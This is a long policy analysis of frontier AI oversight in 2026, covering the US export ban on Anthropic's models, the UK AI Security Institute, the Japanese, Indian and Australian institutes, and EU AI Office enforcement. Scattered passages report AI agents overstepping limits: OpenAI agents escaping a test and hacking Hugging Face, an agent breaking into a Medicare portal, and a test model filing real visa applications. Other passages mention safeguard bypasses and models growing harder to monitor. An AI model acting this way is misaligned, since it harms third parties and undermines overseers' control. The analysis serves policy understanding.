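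The main legal doubt is whether using a model remotely counts as an export. A person in Paris who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but the model's weights stay on a server and the user never sees them. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a "release", because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations.

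Commerce could reply that users can copy a model by distillation, which means collecting a huge number of its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that it can run. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export. The comparison is good, though weaker if distillation is much easier than reconstructing source code.

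In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers two narrower theories. Commerce could control the weights, which are clearly technology, but this would hardly affect customers, who never receive them. It would mainly stop Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the model, including some who might be needed to fix it. Alternatively, a dangerous answer could count as "technology" if it contained information needed to build a controlled hacking tool. That theory might justify blocking certain answers, but the letter restricted whole models.

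In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein thinks it did so because existing law has traditionally not covered such access. The vote is some evidence of that gap but doesn't prove it, since legislators sometimes pass bills to settle a doubt. Rozenshtein still considers the ban's legal framework plausible on its face, so it is unclear whether the ban had a legal mandate. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court little to decide.

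### The security case for the ban

The government had a serious reason to worry, because researchers at Amazon had reported a way around the safeguards meant to prevent Fable 5 from being used in cyberattacks. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital or a bank repair its systems, but it can also help someone attack them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so a false alarm would have hurt Amazon's own interests.

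David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A senior official told Politico that the ban was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". If the danger was as grave as officials believed, months of public consultation would have been absurd.

Anthropic disputed the danger, saying the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. No tester had discovered a general way to unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

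If Anthropic was right about the other models, an attacker could have switched to one of them. The ban also weakened security, because foreign companies and governments lost a tool they were using to repair their systems. Foreign AI safety institutes, which might have checked the government's claim, lost access too.

Some critics suspected that the export ban was revenge. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the ban as further proof that the Pentagon had been right. But two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, which suggests that fear of hacking was at least part of the motive.

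The security case justifies a temporary emergency order. It is a much weaker reason for keeping the criteria secret after the emergency, because a company can't try to meet a standard it has never seen.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day Commerce eased the ban on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to "a small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had asked for this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" to release the model broadly.

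In early August the administration reportedly completed the framework that Trump had ordered in June, but did not publish it. Several senators wrote to ask what it contained. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In September Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without explaining how the government would check compliance.

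The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, even though the June order rules it out. The sequence of events is the best evidence for this. According to Axios, as quoted by 9to5Mac, the administration had tried to stop Anthropic from releasing its model and failed. It then used export controls. OpenAI, the next developer to receive a request, wanted an open launch but gave it up when the government asked, and went ahead once the government approved.

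The argument has gaps. OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate, such as caution or its government contracts, and two companies in one summer are a small sample. The think tank is also a firm critic of Trump, and Conner wrote both its article and the October one, so the two are not independent judgements. Still, the request clearly changed the timing of GPT-5.6's public release, and OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

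The term "licensing" is too generous here, because an applicant for an ordinary licence can read the requirements, get a decision and usually appeal against it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the Anthropic ban the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which an administration, before an election, lets one party's national committee use a new model early and denies it to the other party's. There is no sign that this has happened, but under a secret framework outsiders would not know if it had.

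### Three readings of federal control

One could read the whole arrangement as a paper Leviathan. CISA, one of the three agencies that Trump told to build the testing process, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. It had no Senate-confirmed head as of June, and the White House proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. The Treasury understands threats to banks but lacks broader expertise in AI. The NSA, by contrast, escaped deep cuts, and Budd's letter describes its cybersecurity expertise as world-class, though the administration removed its leaders in 2025.

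In this work, CISA may well be a Paper Leviathan in the loose sense that its duties have outgrown its means. But the label does not fit federal control over model releases. The Commerce Department removed a model from every country in the world in an evening, while Colombia's government, a Paper Leviathan, tried for years to return a farm to its owner and could not.

The despotic reading fits better. Commerce has unclear legal authority but compels companies in fact, which leaves the question of constraint. On the checks that matter most, the answers are poor:

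| Check | Evidence from June to November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Statute that limits discretion | Doubtful whether it covers remote use |
| Published standards | None; the test and the framework are secret |
| Reasons for decisions | Letter gave Anthropic no details of the concern |
| Appeal | No public process for contesting or narrowing a ban |
| Legislative control | Letters from members and a committee vote on a bill |
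| Publication | The press, not the government, released the letter |

Under its final clause, the June order creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court. Such clauses are routine in executive orders, but the framework has no other legal basis that would give developers those rights.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* gives a reason to doubt that the White House alone is in control. Trump told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentioned no other group. The order does not define "trusted partners" or specify how long their early access may last. Large companies could use such a system to keep smaller rivals out, so they might prefer private deals with officials to a published law. If so, the companies share control with the White House, but the public still has no check on it.

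The case for calling the system shackled rests mainly on the courts. An outsider challenged the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label, and a federal judge found it an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, although the government kept fighting the case. Just Security expects that courts would quickly block an openly mandatory licensing scheme without a statute behind it. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate models whose weights are public.

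These limits work better against formal rules than against what the government did in the summer of 2026. When a developer agrees to an informal request, there is no formal decision for a court to overturn or for customers who wanted the model to appeal. Even a formal ban is hard to challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the statute that people normally use to sue federal agencies. A challenger must instead argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

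The quick reversal is weaker evidence of constraint than it looks, because the officials who imposed the ban also lifted it, after private talks and in exchange for promises about Anthropic's future models. No court or committee forced them to. They did face outside pressure, since a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry, but a small developer might not have had the same leverage. Besides writing letters, Congress could hold hearings, withhold funding until it sees the framework, or change the law.

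Control over frontier releases was therefore despotic in December 2026, at least for models that developers host themselves. The label would no longer apply if a court ruled against a ban and Commerce obeyed, or if the government published its criteria and gave companies and the public a way to contest its decisions.

### Weak expertise and wide discretion

The despotic label fits only if the executive is capable, and it is only partly so. BIS can stop a company from offering a model, but it isn't mainly a model-testing agency. It acted on a tip from another company before the classified testing process existed, and Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of the weakness. A body that can remove any model but struggles to tell which ones are dangerous resembles the strict paper type, which is neither capable nor accountable.

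The administration also chose some of this weakness. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, ending a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect developers' safety test results. The administration later cut CISA and removed CAISI's new director within days. This resembles the pattern Acemoglu and Robinson describe, in which rulers leave the state weak. A president who wants to make deals case by case may also not want an expert agency whose published findings would limit those deals.

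But there is little evidence for such a motive. The administration cut many agencies that have nothing to do with AI, so a general dislike of bureaucracy would explain the cuts equally well. Bringing CAISSI's officials into the White House could also be an attempt to get better advice. The system is less than a year old, whereas Colombia's rulers benefited from a weak state for decades. The NSA's expertise also counts against classifying the system as a paper Leviathan, although the agency's process is classified, so it is hard to know how well it has applied that expertise to AI.

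It is best to classify two of the executive's functions separately. The executive is despotic when it stops a release, because its orders take effect and nobody outside it can readily reverse them. It may be a Paper Leviathan in the strict sense when it judges how dangerous a model is, with secret procedures and doubtful expertise. This second label is provisional, and either a published assessment that independent researchers could check or a permanent, well-funded testing staff would count strongly against it.

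### The federal system as a whole

The federal government has strong powers over some AI dangers and almost none over others. The classified process created in June covers only hacking. CAISI is partly responsible for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but it has to rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily. By contrast, the federal road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards, according to ABC News. No federal body does all three for frontier models.

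Models that companies use only internally are another gap. Chatham House points out that a restriction just before release does not slow development. A company could therefore keep using a dangerous model in its own laboratory. Models with public weights are even harder to control, because Commerce could ban further distribution but couldn't recall copies already downloaded.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against an AI company that deceives its customers, and the company can defend itself in court. This ordinary consumer protection is still closer to the work of a shackled Leviathan than a despotic one, even though the president can now remove the commissioners at will.

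A company trying to escape federal oversight would have a fair chance if its model's main danger was biological, or if it published the weights before anyone objected. A company that hosts a model with strong hacking abilities would have a much smaller chance, and might hear nothing from the government for months before being given 90 minutes to comply.

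## Safety institutes without power to compel

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the money and engineers to test frontier models, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone. Like CAISI, its American counterpart, it belongs in the table's unnamed row, for capable bodies without the power to compel. Japan, India and Australia have smaller institutes that also lack these powers, and their capacity is more doubtful.

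### AISI's legal position

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the institute at an AI safety summit in November 2023. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states that the institute "is not a regulator". Its job was to test advanced models, do research and exchange information with companies on a voluntary basis. It would not declare any model safe or take responsibility for release decisions. The government renamed the institute in 2025 but gave it no new powers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh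 and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute still relies on developers' goodwill, and that only legislation could change this.

AISI therefore has no mandate to compel developers, who decide when to launch. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would hold back its next frontier model for six weeks to improve its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay in January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). If he had decided to launch at once, AISI could have advised against it but not stopped him.

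### Money, staff and compute

AISI gets roughly $80 million a year, judging by the Associated Press's comparison with the American centre. It may soon get more. The latest Budget set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), which gives no separate figure for AISI.

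The AI minister, Narayan (2026), says in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that AISI employs "over a hundred exceptional technical experts". A hundred specialists would take less than a third of the budget at $250,000 each, the cost assumed earlier for the American centre. AISI pays less than the private sector, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has recruited well.

If a third of these experts worked on tests, and each test took 30 person-weeks as in the invented example, they could finish about 48 tests a year, enough to cover all 40 releases in the example. The real share and test length may be quite different, but AISI clearly has more capacity than an agency with four inspectors and no computers.

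The government promised the institute priority access to a national computing network that includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. The access is most useful for research and for models with public weights, since closed models usually run on their developers' machines.

AISI's output also suggests real capacity. Its pre-release tests have found dozens of weaknesses in frontier models, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Its testers have also caught AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) doing things nobody asked them to do. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use AISI's free testing software, Inspect.

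### How AISI lost access and got it back

Access is the weakest part of AISI's capacity. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found that the new institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, and asked the next government to identify the developers that had refused. Access seemed much better by June 2026, when a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release.

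On 1 September Anthropic launched a newer version, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to AISI first. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Early reports, such as *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), presented the omission as Anthropic's choice.

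Two weeks later it emerged that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies".

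AISI regained access in October, after Narayan had lobbied Washington for it. This was 17 days after Politico's report, but nearly six weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). On 3 December a Foreign Office minister confirmed in a written answer that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

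AISI kept its staff and computers throughout, so it still counts as having capacity. But a request from a foreign government was enough to stop it testing one of the most important models of the year.

### What a peer told the Lords about Fable 5

On 16 June 2026, four days after the American export controls forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, members of the Lords questioned a minister about AI and national security. One peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of both models before their launch, and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway. They asked the government to give AISI a statutory power to delay or prevent dangerous launches.

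According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models but did not say whether it had found these weaknesses. She said the government had advised companies on how to protect themselves, and that sector regulators were best placed to handle AI risks in their own fields.

Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a general way to unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities does not settle whether the peer is right either. A tester may get around one safeguard without finding a method that defeats them all, and the peer's claim was not only about hacking. The peer cited no source, so the claim remains an allegation.

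Even if it is true, it doesn't prove that the launch was reckless. Testers find some weakness in almost every model, and finding weaknesses early gives a developer the chance to fix them. Whether the launch was reckless depends on whether Anthropic fixed these before launch and how serious any remaining ones were, and the peer addressed neither point. But the exchange does illustrate AISI's legal position. If AISI had considered the remaining weaknesses unacceptable and Anthropic had disagreed, Anthropic could have launched the model anyway.

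### AISI's accountability to Parliament

In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI as part of an inquiry. AISI did not reply until September, and then suggested a date during the party conference season, when MPs would be away. The committee's chair, Byrne, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September to complain that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He copied the letter to Narayan.

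The committee, which had changed its name by then, heard from AISI on 13 October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and representatives of four large developers gave evidence at the same session, so the MPs did not have to rely on AISI's account alone. The complaint did lead to a meeting, though only after a long wait of three months, and the committee published its findings on 18 November.

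AISI's independence from ministers is weaker. It is part of a government department, and no statute protects its director or requires it to publish its results. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised Keir Starmer, then the prime minister. This probably helped AISI's warnings reach the top of government quickly, but it may also have made it awkward for AISI to publish a finding that embarrassed him.

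There are similar overlaps with industry. Matt Clifford, who used to advise the prime minister on AI, has a new lobbying job at Anthropic and intended to go on chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in the committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford does not run AISI, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to develop some of its research with ARIA.

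AISI's accountability does not affect its classification, because its findings bind no one and so developers have nothing to appeal. If Parliament gave AISI the power to stop a launch, this informal accountability would no longer be enough. Developers would need a right of appeal, and so would people harmed by a model that AISI had allowed to launch.

### New measures and the letter to the prime minister

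On 12 October the British government announced measures against AI risks. It will use frontier models to look for flaws in its own computer systems, after two pilots found more than 1,000. It will also prepare for emergencies caused by AI agents and consider how serious AI incidents and near misses "can be identified and reported", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The announcement contains no new powers for AISI. Narayan told companies not to release a system whose risks they could not control, but he had no legal means of making them comply.

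On 29 November, AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but described themselves as highly uncertain.

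Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and had AISI publish it. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked developers to be open with the government. In return he offered them AISI's help with independent testing. In early December the main proposals stood as follows:

| Measure | Status | Whom it would bind |
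|---|---|---|
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament | Essential services, data centres and managed IT providers |
| Reporting of AI incidents and near misses | Under consideration | Undecided |
| International technical standards from AISI | Due before the G20 meeting in Miami | Nobody, unless governments adopt them |
| "Manchester Compact" on AI safety | Planned for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | Countries that agree to it |

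None of these would let AISI demand a model or delay a release. The government hasn't ruled out such powers. Narayan (2026) told Byrne in September that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and said in October that it would legislate where necessary. But the governing Labour Party had already promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the leading developers, as Ritchie notes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*.

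Two parliamentary committees want stronger oversight of AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reports and any power to halt a deployment. The committee also wants controls on models that companies use only internally. In September, Parliament's human rights committee called for a new oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

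### Why AISI is not a paper body

AISI has the means to regulate but no legal mandate, so it is not a Paper Leviathan. More engineers would help a paper regulator, but they would not enable AISI to delay a launch, which would require an Act of Parliament.

Narayan's October speech gives a good example of a paper body. Early in the Industrial Revolution, Parliament passed laws to protect children working in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it appointed four factory inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan used this history to argue that laws need expert institutions. It also shows that expert institutions need legal powers, since the 1833 Act gave the inspectors the right to enter a mill and punish its owner. AISI has at least 25 times as many experts but no comparable right.

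AISI isn't a Shackled Leviathan either, even if it often appears before MPs, because that type requires a mandate. The same classification applies to the whole British system for checking frontier models before release. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told MPs in May that ministers prefer to regulate AI where people use it and have taken powers to bring unregulated chatbots under legal duties. Such rules may make a chatbot safer for children, but they do not authorise anyone to examine a new frontier model before its launch.

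### The case for voluntary access

The government's main argument for the present system is that developers share more with a tester they trust. The minister told the Lords that developers respect AISI and "that is why it has early access". A statute has to define in advance what companies must hand over, and a cautious legal department will hand over nothing more. AISI, working by agreement, can ask for whatever each test requires, such as a version of the model without safeguards or a conversation with the engineers who built it. Companies may also be more open with a tester that cannot use their answers against them.

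Britain also has limited leverage. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts that they are outside British jurisdiction. If a British law were too demanding, a company could sell its model elsewhere first. Strict rules also don't guarantee early access to models. The European Union has a binding AI law, but its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 about three months late and had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine. AISI had tested the original Mythos early without such a law. The comparison is imperfect because ENISA does not enforce the EU's AI law.

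Critics reply that developers can withdraw their goodwill, or another government can make them do so, as happened in September. Voluntary testing also reaches only willing companies, which may not be the ones that most need it. Like a private auditor, AISI has a reason to soften its reports.

Early access also doesn't help much if a company can ignore the results. The committee warns in its report that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public and company assessments of a model differ. A company can also cooperate while controlling what others see, as Anthropic did on 4 December when it refused to give the committee the full version of an outside report on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, explained that the withheld passages were commercially sensitive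 and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that withholding them made the report harder to verify and, in the same letter, praised the company's work with AISI.

A British statute might not have changed what happened in September. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a duty to let AISI test models before their release in Britain would not have applied. Under a broader duty, Anthropic would have faced conflicting demands from London and Washington, and it would probably have obeyed Washington. A statute would have made more difference to Fable 5, which was on general sale. If AISI had found a serious weakness, it could have delayed the British launch until Anthropic fixed it.

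On this evidence, voluntary access is a good way to see a model early but a poor way to respond to what the tests find. Parliament could keep the early access and improve the response by leaving AISI as a tester and giving another regulator the power to delay a British launch. Companies might then be more guarded with AISI, since its reports could be used against them. Nobody knows how much more guarded they would be, because no country has tried the same institute both with and without a regulator that can delay launches.

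### Japan's institute and the AI Promotion Act

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that works on software and cybersecurity. The institute had roughly 30 staff in late 2025, and the government planned to double that number. It has published guides on how to evaluate AI systems and how to attack them to find weaknesses. It has also worked with other national institutes to test models in several languages.

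Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, but the Act did not make Japan's AI Safety Institute a regulator. It set up an AI policy headquarters under the prime minister and required a national plan. It also lets the government investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and give guidance to the companies involved. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the Act sets no fines for those that don't.

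This could still have some effect, because Japanese companies often follow official guidance that isn't binding. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials to penalise a company for declining such guidance, and a company can go to court if they do. The law therefore limits hidden compulsion, such as the imaginary ministry's threat to withdraw contracts.

The institute itself has no mandate. It has shown that it can write testing methods and take part in joint tests, but 30 people could not examine every frontier model in depth. For its work on standards, it belongs in the same unnamed row as AISI. Its capacity to test frontier models before release is unproven, so one could also argue that it fits the absent type in that area.

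### India's network of universities

India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025. A small centre within the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme to develop the country's AI industry, coordinates researchers at universities and other partner institutions. Most of the expertise therefore belongs to the partners, and the centre's headcount would not be comparable with AISI's. The partners' projects include tools for detecting deepfakes, reducing bias and auditing algorithms.

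India's AI safety institute cannot demand access to a model or block a release. India's AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, recommend relying on existing laws for now and give the institute the job of research, testing and advice.

A network like this can draw on many more specialists than a ministry could hire. Its work on bias in Indian languages may also matter more to most Indians than the dangers that AISI looks for. The network is less suited to testing a frontier model in the two weeks before launch, which requires a permanent team with secure computers and agreements with developers. The institute is better known for its research projects than for pre-launch tests. For such testing, India provisionally fits the absent type, because the institute has no mandate and has demonstrated little capacity. Indian AI oversight in general doesn't fit that type, because the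 IT ministry can order online platforms to take down unlawful content, including content made with AI.

### Australia's institute and the Medicare breach

Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025 with A$29.9 million in funding, roughly a quarter of what AISI gets in a year. It was to start work in early 2026 inside the industry department. The institute monitors and tests AI systems and advises the government, but it has no power to compel developers. In May 2026 it agreed to track advances in frontier AI with AISI, including its use in cyberattacks and cyber defence, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026).

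In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

For about three months, the delay still kept Australian officials from checking what the agent had reached, looking for the same flaw in other portals, warning other agencies or finding out for themselves that the effects were minor. If the agent had copied patients' records, those patients would have gone just as long without knowing.

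Data breach laws do not solve this problem, because they usually require the organisation that holds the data to report the breach. Here that was the government, which didn't know about the break-in. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would similarly make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, which does not help if the agent's developer has noticed the attack but the victim hasn't. The British government's review of incident reporting could close this gap by requiring developers to report too.

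Such a duty needs careful drafting. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. California already had a law on reporting AI incidents, but officials there said this one fell below its threshold. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI says the public has learned of recent incidents only through researchers, government testers and the companies involved.

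Some developers report incidents that they have no legal duty to report. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real US government website after a practice version of the form failed to load. The company itself told the government, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). But the model had filed the applications in May and August. A White House task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately.

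A developer can't report what it hasn't noticed, so a legal duty to report would also have to make companies monitor their agents and record what the agents do. Someone outside the company would then need the right to read those records. Australia's safety institute would be an obvious candidate, but at present it would need OpenAI's permission to see them.

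## Regulators with binding AI laws

The European Union, South Korea and California have all passed laws that bind AI developers, but the penalties differ. The EU can take a frontier model off the market and fine its developer billions of euros. South Korea's largest fine is 30 million won, about €18,000, and the government has promised not to impose any before late January 2027. California's attorney general can ask a court for up to $1 million per violation. Courts can overrule the regulator in all three places, so the classification depends mainly on capacity.

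### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies directly in all 27 member states. It covers AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. National authorities supervise most of the systems, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the models through its AI Office.

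Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

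Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the AI Office can now demand a developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows it to evaluate the model itself. It can use independent experts and access the model's source code.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules, which provide for deeper access than most outside testers get. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, the computers that host it and every kind of access the developer's own employees have. It may also make the developer switch off logging, so the developer can't see which tests the evaluators run. These rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings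 Implementing Act*, eight days after the powers themselves.

According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Office can require a developer, after an evaluation, to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers its own solution, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the case. In an emergency, the Commission can block a model before opening formal proceedings, provided there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the law.

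The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The same limit applies to a developer that refuses to hand over documents or access. (Christoph gives a limit of 1 per cent for such refusals, but the article contains no lower limit.)

The EU AI Act does not require developers to get permission before a launch, so the AI Office has to find a problem and then act on it. The Office also has less power over a model that nobody offers in Europe, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

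### How companies can contest its decisions

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer's outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file. The developer's own staff can see only the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed.

The developer can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Under the EU treaties, a company has two months to ask the General Court to annul other decisions, such as an order to withdraw a model. The order stays in force unless the judges suspend it, so a model could stay off the market throughout the case.

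The AI Office has not yet lost a case, but the Commission has lost many competition cases and obeyed the rulings. In 2009 it fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022, the Commission repaid it, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2024. The courts therefore constrain the Commission, but a frontier model would be obsolete long before a 15-year case ended.

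Outsiders who think the Office is too lenient have fewer options. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Office about its developer, and employees can report violations through a confidential channel. But a member of the public who wanted to sue would normally have to show that the decision concerned them directly and individually, which few people could. The Office must publish its decisions on the AI systems it supervises, but Article 101 requires the Commission only to inform a board of member states about fines on model developers "as appropriate".

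The Office is also part of the Commission, which negotiates trade with the United States. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The fine shows that the Commission will sometimes act against a large American company despite some political backlash, but it doesn't rule out a quiet request to go easy on an AI developer during trade talks. Overall, the Office passes the test of constraint, though the constraints on overreach are clearer than those on inaction.

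### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Office asked about safety, security and training methods, and put extra questions to developers whose models pose systemic risk.

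The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the EU's new rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although the Office can fine it for a false answer. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models, and the developer "shall supply the information requested". The title may therefore be only a courtesy, but if a developer refused to answer, a court might have to decide whether it was allowed to.

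The Office soon had specific incidents to investigate. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both developers voluntarily gave the Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by the broadcaster Euronews. This meets one of the tests of capacity, because the Office read the documents and decided they weren't enough.

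By 24 November the Commission had asked both companies for more. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The public record then stood as follows:

| Power | Use from 2 August to 24 November 2026 |
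|---|---|
| Demand information | Over 30 companies in August, then follow-up requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evaluate a model | None announced |
| Order changes, withdrawal or recall | None announced |
| Fine a developer | None announced |

It is unclear whether the Act covers incidents like these, in which models escape from a test, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that its agents were still in a laboratory test, and the Commission could reply that it stopped being a laboratory test when they reached someone else's servers. If the Commission loses that argument, it will have less power over models before release than its procedural rules suggest.

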